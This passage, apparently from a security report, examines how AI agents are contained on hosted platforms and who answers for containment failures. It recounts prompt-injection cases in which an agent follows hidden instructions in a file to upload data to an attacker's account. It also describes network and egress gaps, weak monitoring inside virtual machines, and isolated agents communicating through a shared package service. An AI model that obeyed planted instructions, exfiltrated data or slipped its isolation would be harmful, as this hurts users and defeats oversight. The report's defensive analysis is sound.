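  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___refund_delivery",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<shop-gateway>"
) when {
  context.input.amount <= 20
};
```

If the agent asks to refund 15 euros on order 12345, the gateway gives Cedar the caller's identity, the tool's name, the gateway's name and the tool's arguments. The rule permits this refund but not one of 450 euros. The gateway blocks any call that no rule permits, and any call that a rule forbids, even if another rule permits it.

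The caller's identity comes from a signed login token, which the model can't alter, but the model supplies the arguments. The rule can therefore limit the refund amount, but it can't verify that order 12345 was late. It also can't count earlier refunds because, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the only context available to a rule is the tool's input. An agent could refund 20 euros a hundred times unless the tool keeps its own count.

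Rules can also contain mistakes, a problem the research systems in Rashidi's survey didn't address. Cedar has no loops, so AWS can analyse its rules mathematically and find some of these errors. In one of AWS's examples, a shop allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. Someone then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new rule allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused, even though the added condition looks stricter. AWS's analysis shows that the new rule is more permissive, but the developer still has to decide whether that was intended.

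### What a tool rule cannot see

A rule is much less useful when the tool runs code. Suppose the shop adds a `run_python` tool whose only argument is a program. The gateway receives the program as text, and AWS's *Limitations* says that Cedar can match text only with simple wildcards. A rule could block any program that contains `delete`, but a program can assemble that word from two halves while it runs. The rule would also block a harmless program with `delete` in a comment. In practice, the sandbox has to limit what the code does, although the gateway can still control who may run it.

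The agent can also bypass the gateway if it has another way to reach the same service. AWS describes a coding agent that works in a Lambda MicroVM and deploys software through the gateway. The gateway blocks deployments to the live service but allows test deployments. This protects the live service only if the agent can't deploy to it directly with AWS's command-line tools, so AWS tells developers to block direct access in the MicroVM's network settings. Withholding deployment rights from the MicroVM's role would be a sensible second barrier in case the network rules have a gap.

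When the gateway lists tools for the agent, it omits any that its rules would always refuse. AWS presents this as protection, reasoning that an agent can't call a tool it doesn't know about. But a model could guess a tool's name, so refusing the call matters more than hiding the tool.

### A leak through an approved domain

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The user chooses a folder to share with it, and a proxy limits which sites the code can contact. The proxy had to allow `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work.

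An outside party showed Anthropic how an attacker could use this permission. A malicious file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's key. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the proxy let the files through to the attacker's account because the destination was on its list of allowed destinations.

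Anthropic concluded that allowing an agent to reach a domain gives it every function available there. In this case, permission to contact the model also let the agent upload files to any customer's account. The same applies to GitHub, or to a storage service that holds many companies' files under one host name.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, which decrypts requests to its API and accepts only those that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. Code that gained full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to interfere with the proxy.

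A credential proxy outside the sandbox can sometimes keep stolen data out of an attacker's account. Vercel's firewall can replace an authentication header as well as add one. If it replaces the header on every request to a host, it overwrites any attacker's key there, and the data goes to the developer's own account. The attacker may still succeed if the service also accepts keys elsewhere in a request. Anthropic's placeholders seem to offer less protection, because the proxy replaces only its own placeholders and would presumably forward an attacker's key unchanged.

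Anthropic also observes that its hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor held up, while the proxy it wrote itself failed. This is one company's experience, but it matters for developers on hosted platforms, who often have to rely on their own proxies, tools and rules. These have had far less testing than the operating system features they replace.

### Which controls can move outside

Egress control and credential placement can move almost entirely outside the agent's environment if the host blocks all other routes out. A system-call filter can't move, because only the layer that receives the calls can refuse them. For most other controls, the part that concerns outside services can move, but the part that concerns the machine has to stay.

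| Control | What can move outside | What stays with the runtime or host |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | Nothing | All of it |
| Dropped privileges | Rights over cloud services and tools | Rights over the machine |
| File limits | Data that the agent reaches only through a narrow tool | Access to files already in the sandbox |
| Egress control | The list of destinations and the checks on requests | Closing every other route |
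| Resource limits | Limits on requests and spending | Limits on memory, processor time and processes |
| Credential placement | Keys that a proxy can add to requests | Keys that a program needs for signing or other local work |
| Per-session reset | The decision to start a new sandbox | Deleting the old one's files and processes |
| Logging | Records of requests and tool calls | Records of commands and file access |

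KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that in December AWS previewed dollar limits on model spending. This kind of resource limit can stop an agent that calls its model endlessly, but not a fork bomb.

Logs kept outside the sandbox can also miss the important event. In the Cowork case, a record of destinations would have shown an ordinary connection to an approved host. Companies using Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor any activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

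Controls outside the runtime also depend on the sandbox's isolation. Cloudflare and Vercel both run their proxies on the same physical machine as the sandbox. Code that broke out of its microVM and took over that machine could therefore attack the proxy, change its rules or read its keys. A proxy on a separate machine would be harder to reach. Narrow permissions would still limit what an attacker could do with stolen keys.

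## How can a developer check isolation that the host runs?

A developer who runs their own server can check the kernel version, system-call filter and firewall rules. On a hosted platform, the developer can't see most of this and has to rely on documentation, audit reports, published source code, logs, tests from inside the sandbox and, on some platforms, signed statements from the hardware. In 2026, security researchers described several platforms whose isolation or default permissions were weaker than the documentation suggested.

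### What documentation can tell a developer

A developer can read the provider's documentation to learn what it intends to guarantee, but the documentation often lacks detail. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, complained in May 2026 that sandboxing products are "rarely thoroughly documented", which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He made the complaint while praising Anthropic's account of its own sandboxes as an exception.

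In *Bedrock Agents Code Interpreter Execution Environment*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer forum, a customer had read that an older AWS tool ran agents' code in a "sandboxed environment" and asked exactly what that meant. The customer wanted to know whether the code could use the internet or any other network, and whether an agent could leak an attached file. The accepted answer said that the code had no internet access. That may well have been true, but a customer deciding whether to upload confidential files had only a forum reply to rely on.

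### "Complete isolation" on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

A host's precise description of its isolation can also be wrong. The Code Interpreter in AgentCore, AWS's agent platform, runs code that an agent writes. Developers choose whether its network mode is Public, Sandbox or one that uses their own private network (VPC). AWS originally advertised Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that code in this mode could still send address lookups to the public internet, which was enough to leak data.

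BeyondTrust reported the flaw to AWS on September 1, 2025, and AWS reproduced it within three days. AWS deployed a fix on November 1 but had rolled it back by November 17. On December 23, it said it would change the documentation instead of fixing the flaw. AWS rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10, then said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". It explained that Sandbox mode needed lookups to reach S3, its file storage service, and that customers who wanted complete isolation should use VPC mode. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS fixed the flaw on April 15.

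AWS had therefore known about the gap since early September, but apparently still promised complete isolation in its documentation in late December. A customer who read the documentation carefully during those months would have been misled.

AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access to AWS services". This description is more accurate, but developers still have to work out what the limit is. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms that the April fix works but finds that code in Sandbox mode can read from and write to S3 storage belonging to other organizations. AWS designed the mode to allow S3 access, and Sonrai points out that AWS can't know which storage each customer needs. As in the Claude Cowork leak, access to an approved service includes access to an attacker's account on that service. Sonrai recommends VPC mode with a policy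 that lists the permitted storage.

### Default permissions that reach too far

AgentCore also has a starter toolkit that automatically creates a role for each new agent. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that these roles covered the whole AWS account instead of one agent's resources. An agent with such a role could read other agents' stored conversations, start other agents and download the software of unrelated programs.

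AWS told Unit 42 that the roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to the documentation. The warning helps only developers who read it, and starter toolkits attract people who want to get started without reading much documentation. BeyondTrust also criticised the toolkit's default role, because it could read every secret in the account's secret store. With a role like that, a small gap in the network restrictions could expose far more than the file the agent was working on.

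Researchers found a similar problem in Vertex AI Agent Engine, a Google Cloud service that hosts agents. By default, the service ran each agent under an identity that Google manages. According to Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, this identity could read all the stored files in the customer's project and some of Google's private software images. Its access token also covered services such as Gmail and Google Drive, and customers couldn't narrow its scope. The agent still couldn't open anyone's email, because by default it lacked a second permission that those services require.

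Google revised its documentation to explain which identities the service uses. It advised customers to supply their own service account (an identity for a program) with only the permissions the agent needs. Google also confirmed that the default identity can't alter the software images in production, so an attacker couldn't have used it to plant code in other customers' agents. Two months earlier, Shparaga and Hasson (2026), working separately, had reported in *Double Agent* that default settings in two parts of the same product, Vertex AI, let users with few rights take over more powerful identities.

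Permissions are among the easier things to check from outside. A developer can read a role's permissions in their own cloud account, and Google's documentation already listed the permissions of its default identity. But the developer has to know the identity exists before looking up its permissions.

Other platforms have had gaps in their network restrictions. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported that the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code had a path to the public internet. OpenAI closed it on February 20, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. In October, Smalley's *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (2026) described a flaw that the security startup AIR had found in Vercel's list of allowed destinations. The flaw could let an agent send data to destinations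 not on the list.

Most of these findings come from companies that sell security products and so have a reason to stress the danger. The core findings are still credible, because AWS, Google and OpenAI each changed a product or its documentation in response. The cases are little help in estimating how common such gaps are, because researchers rarely publish tests that find none.

### Audits, source code and attestation

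An auditor can examine systems that a provider won't show to customers. For example, NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed AWS's claims about Nitro, the hardware and hypervisor beneath its rented virtual machines. AWS (2026) dates the review to 2023. Such a report is good evidence about the system as it was when the auditors examined it. This review couldn't have revealed the gap in AgentCore's Sandbox mode, because AWS introduced that mode later and the gap lay in a network setting. So a developer should check an audit's date and the product it covered before relying on it.

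Published source code lets anyone look for flaws. gVisor and Firecracker are open source, and Anthropic published Claude Code's sandbox program so that outsiders could audit it. Developers can run the exact version they have read on their own machines, but on a hosted platform they can't tell from the public code which version the provider runs or how the provider has configured it. For example, reading gVisor's code would not have revealed the six extra hosts that Pluto Security found in a token on Anthropic's platform.

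A provider can also change a hosted sandbox after the developer has checked it. Anthropic makes the same point about tools, noting that a user can pin the version of a local tool, while a remote tool may change at any time after approval. A developer who tested AgentCore's Sandbox mode in early November 2025 would presumably have found the gap closed, but that result would have been wrong a few weeks later.

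Hardware attestation solves part of this problem. When a machine starts, a trusted chip or hypervisor calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software the machine loads. It then signs the fingerprint with a key that the software can't read. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one they expected.

AWS offers attestation for its rented virtual machines and for Nitro Enclaves, small isolated environments attached to them. According to AWS, customers can use attestation to confirm that an enclave runs only authorized code, and its key management service can restrict sensitive material to the customer's own enclaves. If someone replaces the software, the enclave no longer gets the keys.

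Attestation shows which software started, but not whether that software has flaws. It also doesn't protect against prompt injection, since an agent that follows a hidden instruction is still running on authorized software. The developer has to trust the hardware maker, which in this case is also the host. They also need to know the correct fingerprint in advance. That is simple for software they built, but on a managed agent platform the provider would have to publish fingerprints for its own software.

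### Testing from inside the sandbox

A developer can test how a sandbox behaves instead of relying on its documentation, for example by running a program that tries to reach a forbidden address. If the program reaches it, the restriction doesn't work, but a failed attempt shows only that this particular route was blocked when the test ran.

Test results are also easy to misread. In BeyondTrust's first test of AgentCore, the program inside the sandbox seemed unable to connect. The researchers discovered the gap only because they were also watching their own server outside the sandbox, which had received the lookup. A developer who tests egress control should likewise check whether any traffic reached the receiving server.

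The table lists a suggested harmless check for each of the eight controls. A developer can run these checks in their own sandbox before giving the agent real data.

| Control | Check | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | Try an operation the filter should refuse, such as creating a namespace | Whether the kernel or hypervisor beneath has flaws |
| Dropped privileges | Print the user's identity and capabilities; read the role's permissions in the cloud account | What other identities the provider uses |
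| File limits | List the readable files; try to write outside the working folder | Whether the provider's staff can read the files |
| Egress control | Contact a server the developer owns, by name and by numeric address, and read that server's log | Routes the developer didn't try |
| Resource limits | Use slightly more memory than the limit | How the limit holds up against deliberate attacks |
| Credential placement | Search environment variables and files for keys | How well the host protects the keys it holds |
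| Per-session reset | Leave a marker file and a background process, then look for both in the next session | Whether the provider keeps a copy |
| Logging | Perform a few known actions and look for them in the log | Which other events the log omits |

These checks are worth automating so that the developer can repeat them after an update or on a schedule. A provider's terms may forbid trying to break the isolation itself, and the attempt can lead into systems that belong to someone else, as Unit 42's research led into Google's private files. A developer who wants to try this should get permission first.

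Testing sandboxes one at a time can also miss connections between them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI test agents behind the break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared software package service. OpenAI ran these agents on its own systems, so it had far more access than a customer of a hosted platform. A developer who runs several agents should therefore run two sessions at once and check whether one can leave something for the other in a shared cache, folder or service.

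### What isolation hides from the developer

After testing, the developer depends on logs to learn what an agent is doing. AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* lists logging through CloudTrail, which records requests to AWS services. These records can show who started a session and when, but they don't show every file a program opens inside the sandbox. Anthropic notes that when hidden instructions lead an agent to steal data, the log may show only a successful, authorized request.

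Stronger isolation can make monitoring harder. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor programs, files and connections for signs of an attack. Corporate security teams evaluating Claude Cowork asked Anthropic why their EDR software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Cowork's virtual machine appears to EDR software outside it as a single hypervisor process, and the software can't inspect the programs and files inside. By contrast, commands in a bubblewrap sandbox run on the computer's own kernel, where monitoring software can usually observe them.

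The virtual machine protects the rest of the computer from the agent, but the company can no longer show what happened inside it. This is a particular problem for companies whose compliance rules depend on monitoring every computer.

As a partial remedy, a security team can use Cowork's exported event logs to investigate an incident or notice a suspicious pattern across many users. The logs arrive too late to stop a theft in progress, and they include only the events that Cowork records.

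Unlike a Cowork customer, who owns the computer, a developer on a hosted platform can't install monitoring software outside the sandbox, and the provider may not monitor activity inside it. The developer could run a monitor inside the sandbox if the platform permits it, but an agent with root access could switch it off. Logs from a proxy or tool gateway outside the sandbox are harder for the agent to change.

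### Does a specialist provider still isolate better?

These gaps may matter less than they seem, because most developers would probably build worse isolation themselves. The evidence for this is strong where the goal is to keep customers apart.

In June 2026, AWS released a component that enforces the separation between virtual machines on its newest Graviton5 servers. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi explains that AWS used formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves as specified. Unlike testing, which can try only some situations, a proof covers every situation the mathematical model allows. AWS proved that the component prevents anyone unauthorized from reading or changing a virtual machine's private data. The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. Few developers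 could produce anything comparable for their own servers. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

In the same article that exposed the AgentCore gap, BeyondTrust praised AWS for running the code in microVMs and said that other companies hosting agents isolate them less well. Prasakis's small survey suggested that developers often do little to isolate agents on their own machines, too. Using a well-known product doesn't guarantee good isolation either, since Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* that leading coding agents' sandboxes were also less secure than their makers claimed.

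The reply is much weaker when the threat to a developer's data is the developer's own agent. AWS's proof covers the separation between virtual machines, but not Firecracker, AgentCore's network modes or the roles that a toolkit creates. The AgentCore and Vertex AI researchers found ways for an agent to send out or read data belonging to the customer who had deployed it. They didn't report reaching another customer's data.

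A developer without a security team can reasonably leave the kernel and hypervisor to a specialist. They should still choose the network mode and the agent's role themselves, and test both.

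## How do platforms divide responsibility with developers?

Cloud providers state in a written "shared responsibility model" which security duties are theirs and which are the customer's. Companies that host agents have begun to publish their own versions. These documents assign tasks but don't by themselves settle who is legally liable for a failure.

### Duties follow control

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* separates security "of" the cloud, which is AWS's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's (here, the agent developer's). Whoever controls a component has to secure it. AWS runs the buildings, hardware and virtualization layer, so it protects those. Someone who rents a virtual machine from EC2 controls its operating system, so they must install updates, maintain the software, configure the firewall that AWS supplies, and manage the machine's login credentials and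 role. With the storage service S3, AWS also runs the operating system, and the customer only has to manage the data and decide who can access it.

A platform and its customer can also divide control of a single task. AWS's *Shared responsibility* describes two arrangements for patching managed services. Where many customers share a service, AWS installs patches without asking them. Where each customer has a separate copy, AWS develops and tests the patch, but the customer chooses when to install it, within a period that AWS sets. A flaw in AWS's own software can therefore go unpatched for a while if the customer delays the update.

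The table applies the rule to three AWS products. The managed harness is a version of AgentCore in which AWS runs the agent loop as well as the machine. AWS's texts on EC2 and Lambda don't mention agents, so the two products' entries for the agent loop and hostile input follow from the developer's responsibility for the application.

| Duty | Virtual machine (EC2) | Lambda function | AgentCore managed harness |
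|---|---|---|---|
| Keep customers apart | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Update the operating system | Developer | AWS | AWS, but the developer rebuilds any container image they supply |
| Maintain the agent loop | Developer | Developer | AWS |
| Set the role's permissions | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Set network rules | Developer | Developer, through a VPC | Developer |
| Deal with hostile input | Developer | Developer | Developer |

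AWS runs more of the machine on its more managed products, but the developer remains responsible for permissions, network rules and hostile input on all of them. An agent that follows a hidden instruction does most of its damage through these three. Moving to a more managed product therefore removes a lot of maintenance but little of the work of containing the agent.

### What AWS leaves to the developer of a managed agent

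AWS's *Security and access controls* divides responsibility for the managed harness between AWS and the developer. AWS is responsible for the microVM, kernel patches and the harness's own code. The developer's responsibilities include the commands the agent runs, the sources of its instructions and "prompt injection prevention". The developer must also make sure that each user reaches only their own session. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* explains that AgentCore doesn't enforce this restriction.

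Developers also have to check requests before passing them to the harness. A request can contain model settings, which the harness forwards unchanged. One of these settings lets a caller redirect the model request, including its signature and session credentials, to any address. AWS suggests that developers remove such settings if they don't fully trust their callers. It compares the harness to Lambda and other services that accept whatever an authorized caller sends.

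AWS now takes responsibility for one of these checks, validating the structure of requests. Until the end of July 2026, an authenticated caller could put a tool call in the last message of a request, and the harness could run the tool without calling the model, bypassing any safeguards attached to it. After two outside researchers reported the flaw, AWS began rejecting such messages on its own servers, so developers didn't have to do anything, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026). Developers who bring their own agent loop to AgentCore still have to make this check themselves, because the loop is theirs.

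The rule fits less well inside the microVM. AWS runs a program there, the platform server, which manages the session and can provide shell access. Yet AWS makes the developer responsible for "everything running within the microVM", including whatever passes between the agent and this server. It recommends blocking the agent's tools from contacting the microVM's local address, where the server listens. This is feasible for a tool that fetches web pages but much harder for one that runs arbitrary shell commands. AWS points out that any damage stays within the session, which protects its other customers but leaves the data in that session at risk.

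### Four other versions

In its security model for self-hosted sandboxes, Anthropic takes responsibility for protecting the sessions and the work queue, isolating customers from one another, and minimizing what goes into the agent's context. The developer is responsible for nearly everything about the sandbox, including its image, privileges, network access and keys.

Anthropic also lists what it cannot do. It doesn't inspect the developer's image or worker (the program that carries out the agent's tool calls), so it can't detect tampering with either. Its security boundary stops at the sandbox, so it can't isolate tools from one another inside it. Once session content reaches the developer's machine, Anthropic can't delete it. It can notice unusual use of a key but can't know that the key has leaked. The developer has to revoke the key, and the revocation takes effect on the worker's next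 request.

Most of these limits exist because the developer controls the machine. The limit on inspection is partly Anthropic's choice, since it could in principle require hardware attestation of the image. It would still have to judge software it didn't build.

A developer can attach a memory store, which keeps notes between sessions, as read-only. Anthropic then refuses changes to the original, but the agent's shell commands can still alter the working copy in the sandbox, and later tool calls in the same session read the altered version. The developer is responsible for preventing this, and has to turn off the shell, even though it is useful, and avoid custom tools that write to the sandbox's files.

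Alibaba Cloud's *Shared Responsibility* covers a hosted sandbox for AI-generated code. The platform starts and stops sandboxes, isolates them and checks who may manage them. Users decide what code may run and which files, networks and credentials it can reach. They also have to set time limits and remove secrets from the output. Alibaba Cloud lists eight "shared risks", such as leaked credentials and network abuse. It tells users to identify these risks but doesn't say how the work of preventing them is divided.

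On Replit, people build and publish apps with an agent that Replit makes and runs. Replit is therefore responsible for the agent loop and the operating system, while the customer reviews the code and approves sensitive actions. Replit describes most of the split in three patterns. Replit supplies settings, and the customer chooses them. Replit detects problems on the platform, and the customer fixes problems in the app. Each vets the tools it brings in.

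Guidewire, which sells software to insurers, compares its platform to a secure engine that still needs a safe driver. Its division of responsibility is the most specific about defaults. It states whether each control is always on, and if not, whether the developer can configure it or must build it. Guidewire says it wants to prevent teams from leaving work undone because they assume the platform does it.

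| Duty | Anthropic, self-hosted sandbox | Alibaba Cloud | Replit | Guidewire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation between customers | Anthropic in its own systems; developer between their own users | Platform between sandboxes; developer for storage and keys | Replit | Guidewire; developer must not build ways around it |
| Hardening | Developer | Platform for isolation; developer for packages in templates | Replit | Guidewire reviews images and tests the runtime |
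| Egress | Developer | Developer | No entry for network rules; customer approves outbound calls | No entry for network rules; developer authorizes each tool |
| Credentials | Developer stores and replaces keys | Developer; platform supplies basic protection for its own keys | Replit stores secrets; customer manages them | Guidewire passes on the user's identity; developer must rely on it |
| Isolation between tools | Developer | No entry; developer separates tasks | No entry; each party vets its own tools | Guidewire checks calls; developer defines what each tool accepts |
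| Logging | Developer for content on their machines | Developer removes sensitive data | Replit supplies workspace logs; customer reviews them and logs the app | Guidewire removes personal data from standard traces; developer checks added fields |
| Detection of misuse | Anthropic can spot unusual key use; developer must revoke the key | No entry for a running agent | Replit for the platform; customer for the app | Guidewire flags known attack patterns; developer reviews them and adds checks |

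All four companies take responsibility for isolating customers from one another, which also protects their own business. They differ most on who restricts outbound network traffic (egress). Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud clearly assign this to the developer, whereas Replit and Guidewire have no entry for network rules, though that doesn't prove they lack such settings. The gap may matter less on Guidewire, where a tool can't run until the developer authorizes it, unless that tool accepts any web address.

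The companies in the table also use the same words differently. For Anthropic, isolation between tools means preventing one program from interfering with another. Guidewire's *Securing Agents on the Merlin Platform* describes tool boundaries that control which calls may run and with what arguments. A developer could have either protection without the other.

### Dividing the agent by layer

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. "Harness" here means the instructions and guardrails the model operates under, rather than the program that runs the agent's loop. The environment includes where the agent runs and which files, websites and systems it can access. Anthropic argues that a well-trained model is still vulnerable to attack if any other layer is badly configured.

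Anthropic doesn't say who is responsible for each layer. It says, correctly, that defences depend on choices by every party involved, but this leaves developers to work out who should do what. The layers are still useful for finding everything that went wrong in an incident, because they cover more than the sandbox.

### One poisoned file

Suppose the spreadsheet company moves its agent to Claude Managed Agents and creates the environment through Anthropic's API. It attaches a list of all its customers' contact details to every session so the agent can match names in a spreadsheet. A customer then uploads a workbook from a stranger. A hidden sheet in the workbook contains instructions to send the contact list to an outside address, and the agent follows them with a single shell command.

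Nothing broke out of the sandbox, so a stronger kernel boundary would not have helped. The table shows who is responsible for each control that failed or was missing.

| Layer | Missed control | Anthropic runs the sandbox | Developer runs the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Ignore the hidden instruction | Anthropic, without a guarantee | Anthropic, without a guarantee |
| Harness | Require approval for shell commands | Developer; the default is to allow them | Developer; the default is to allow them |
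| Tools | Offer a narrow lookup tool instead of the whole list | Developer | Developer |
| Environment | Keep unneeded customer data out of the sandbox | Developer for attached files; Anthropic for leftovers from earlier sessions | Developer |
| Environment | Block the outside address | Developer chooses the rule; Anthropic enforces it | Developer chooses the rule and enforces it |
| Environment | Notice the transfer | Developer, from the session's events | Developer, from those events and their own network logs |

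The developer is responsible for most of the failures in both columns. Moving the sandbox changes enforcement more than it changes who decides. It can also make the incident worse, because if the company's worker reuses one directory, the agent could send earlier customers' spreadsheets along with the contact list.

Responsibility for the network rule is harder to assign than it looks in the table. In the hosted version, the company was responsible for choosing a rule but never did, so the API applied the open default that Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic recommends `limited` mode unless the agent needs sites that the developer can't list in advance, and warns that "Model behavior is not a security control."

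Responsibility also depends on where the agent sent the list. Suppose the company had used `limited` mode with package managers allowed, and the agent had put the list in an attacker's GitHub account. The company would have opened that route by changing the package setting, but Anthropic chose to include GitHub in that setting. Most of the responsibility would still be the company's, because a careful developer could have read the published list of hosts.

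Suppose instead that the company had listed one legitimate host, and the data went to an attacker's account at sentry.io, one of the six hosts that Pluto Security found in its sandbox's token in April. If the proxy let the request through, the company's list would have been correct and Anthropic would be responsible for the missed control. Anthropic treated the similar leak from Claude Cowork as its responsibility to fix.

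Guidewire's platform would limit this attack differently, because its agents act as the user who started them. The contact list should be out of reach if the developer's tools respect that identity. Guidewire also caps the data a tool can return to the model at about 50,000 characters, though its page still has a note to verify the number. Guidewire's *Securing a Claim Summarization Agent* treats hidden text in a PDF as the classic attack on such an agent, and its defences begin with the system instruction. An instruction makes the attack less likely to work, but it doesn't restrict what the agent can access if the attack succeeds.

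### Duties that the assigned party cannot fully perform

AWS makes developers responsible for preventing prompt injection, even though they don't train the model and, with the managed harness, don't write the agent's loop. Developers can screen a request before sending it, but that won't catch a hostile web page the agent reads during the task. AWS also lets them inspect traffic that passes through its gateway, which helps only with tools connected through the gateway. Replit is more realistic because it promises mitigations but states that it doesn't guarantee prevention, which nobody knows how to achieve completely.

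Alibaba Cloud asks users to validate AI-generated code. Some checks are practical, such as rejecting unexpected packages, but developers need a sandbox largely because they can't reliably recognize harmful programs.

Replit requires its customers to review the agent's code and approve its sensitive actions, and asks them to treat approval as a real review. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests many won't. Customers who use Replit because they can't program will also have trouble judging code that handles logins. Replit suggests asking the agent to write tests and explain its reasoning, which can help, but the agent is then checking its own work.

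Google Cloud makes customers responsible for monitoring their own applications for security incidents. On a hosted platform, customers can do this only with the records the host provides, which may not show a theft.

### Duties that nobody has

Anthropic may be the party best able to see stolen data leaving a customer's sandbox on its hosted platform. Pluto Security found that the proxy decrypted outgoing traffic, which gave Anthropic access to the contents. Anthropic says that it monitors production traffic to block real attacks, but neither its responsibility list nor its networking guide commits it to checking what leaves a sandbox, so developers can't assume that it does. Anthropic has good reasons to be cautious about such checks, which would involve reading confidential data and would sometimes block legitimate work.

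None of the agent-specific lists makes the host responsible for warning developers before it changes a network control, such as Anthropic's list of package sites. Anthropic doesn't keep past versions of an environment's configuration, and advises developers who change theirs often to keep their own record. Without that record, a company investigating a leak may be unable to tell which rules applied at the time.

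The lists also don't specify who determines where an incident began. Replit handles incidents that start in its platform, and customers handle those that start in their apps, data or users' accounts. The poisoned spreadsheet incident has no single starting point under this division, because a user uploaded the file, the model followed the instructions in it, and an open network let the data out. Each party could reasonably expect the other to lead the investigation, and each holds some of the evidence.

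### Does only the developer know what the task needs?

Platforms have good reason to leave so much to developers, because a host can't tell whether an agent sending a customer list to an outside address is stealing data or running a nightly backup. If the host guessed, it would either block useful work or allow too much. Replit says that duties such as access control depend on "context only you have", and Google Cloud calls the customer the expert in their own security and regulatory requirements.

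This argument is convincing for choosing which files, destinations and actions an agent needs, but weaker for defaults. A host can start every sandbox with no network access without knowing the task, as Google does with its Managed Agents API, and let the developer open what is necessary, although some agents will fail on their first run. A host can also keep keys out of the sandbox, or reject malformed requests as AWS now does, without understanding the customer's business.

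Hosting platforms also know things that developers don't. Only Anthropic could have known in advance that its platform would add six hosts to a developer's list, and only AWS knows everything its platform server can do. If duties should go to whoever has the necessary knowledge, then platforms should disclose such details and limit the resulting risks.

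## Who should answer for a containment failure, in law and in principle?

The providers' lists of duties don't settle who pays when an agent does harm. Suppose a developer runs a coding agent in a rented container and tries to confine the agent's commands with bubblewrap, but the host forbids user namespaces to protect its other customers. The host also offers no way to restrict outgoing traffic. The developer goes ahead anyway, with a client's customer records in the container. A hidden instruction in a downloaded package then leads the agent to send the records to a stranger, which costs the client 200,000 euros.

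### Three principles

Three principles could settle who should bear the cost of a containment failure. They overlap with those in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), which divides duties among AI companies partly by control, foreseeability and benefit.

| Principle | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A party should answer only for what it could have changed. Only whoever controls a layer can change it. | Whoever controls the failed layer should answer. |
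| Cheapest prevention | Responsibility should keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions low. A party that would have to pay for the harm has a reason to prevent it. | Whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply should answer. |
| Choice and profit | Whoever takes a risk for gain should not leave others to pay for it. The developer chose the platform and earns money from the agent. | The developer should answer. |

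The control principle seems to favour the developer, since only the host could have allowed user namespaces. But the host's kernel worked as the host intended. The records leaked because several controls were missing at once. The host controlled the namespaces and the network, while the developer controlled which records were in the container, and the principle gives no way to choose between these controls. A host could also escape responsibility under this principle by giving customers controls it knows most of them can't use well.

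The second principle comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that accident costs should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose this leak has a 1% chance of happening each year, for an expected annual loss of 2,000 euros. Moving to a platform with network rules would cost the developer 10,000 euros a year, while the host could add them for 50 euros per customer. If only the developer is liable, accepting the risk is cheaper than moving, so nobody prevents the leak. If the host is liable, it spends the 50 euros. In theory the developer could pay the host to add the rules, but a small customer who accepts standard terms online usually can't negotiate.

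The answer under this principle depends on which precautions one considers. If the developer could have replaced the client's records with invented ones for 20 euros, the developer becomes the cheapest avoider. People rarely know these costs before an accident, and afterwards the missing precaution tends to look cheap and obvious. The principle is more useful for judging one precaution at a time. For example, allowing user namespaces could be expensive for the host because of the risk to its other customers, while a list of permitted destinations carries no such risk.

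Under the third principle, it hardly matters that the host forbade the sandbox. The developer knew that the sandbox had failed and could still have prevented the harm by removing the records, finding another host or not running the agent.

However, developers deserve less blame for a choice they based on wrong information. Customers who picked AgentCore's Sandbox mode while AWS promised "complete isolation" didn't knowingly accept a gap in that isolation. The host also profits from the deployment, so profit can't justify placing the whole loss on the developer.

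The principles work better when applied in sequence than when treated as alternatives. The client should be able to claim from the developer, because it dealt only with the developer and controlled none of the systems involved. The developer should then be able to recover a share from the host for any control that the host misdescribed or could have supplied cheaply. In this example, the developer should bear most of the loss because it went ahead after a visible failure. If the host had advertised a network filter that didn't work, the host should bear most of the loss.

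### The EU's AI Act

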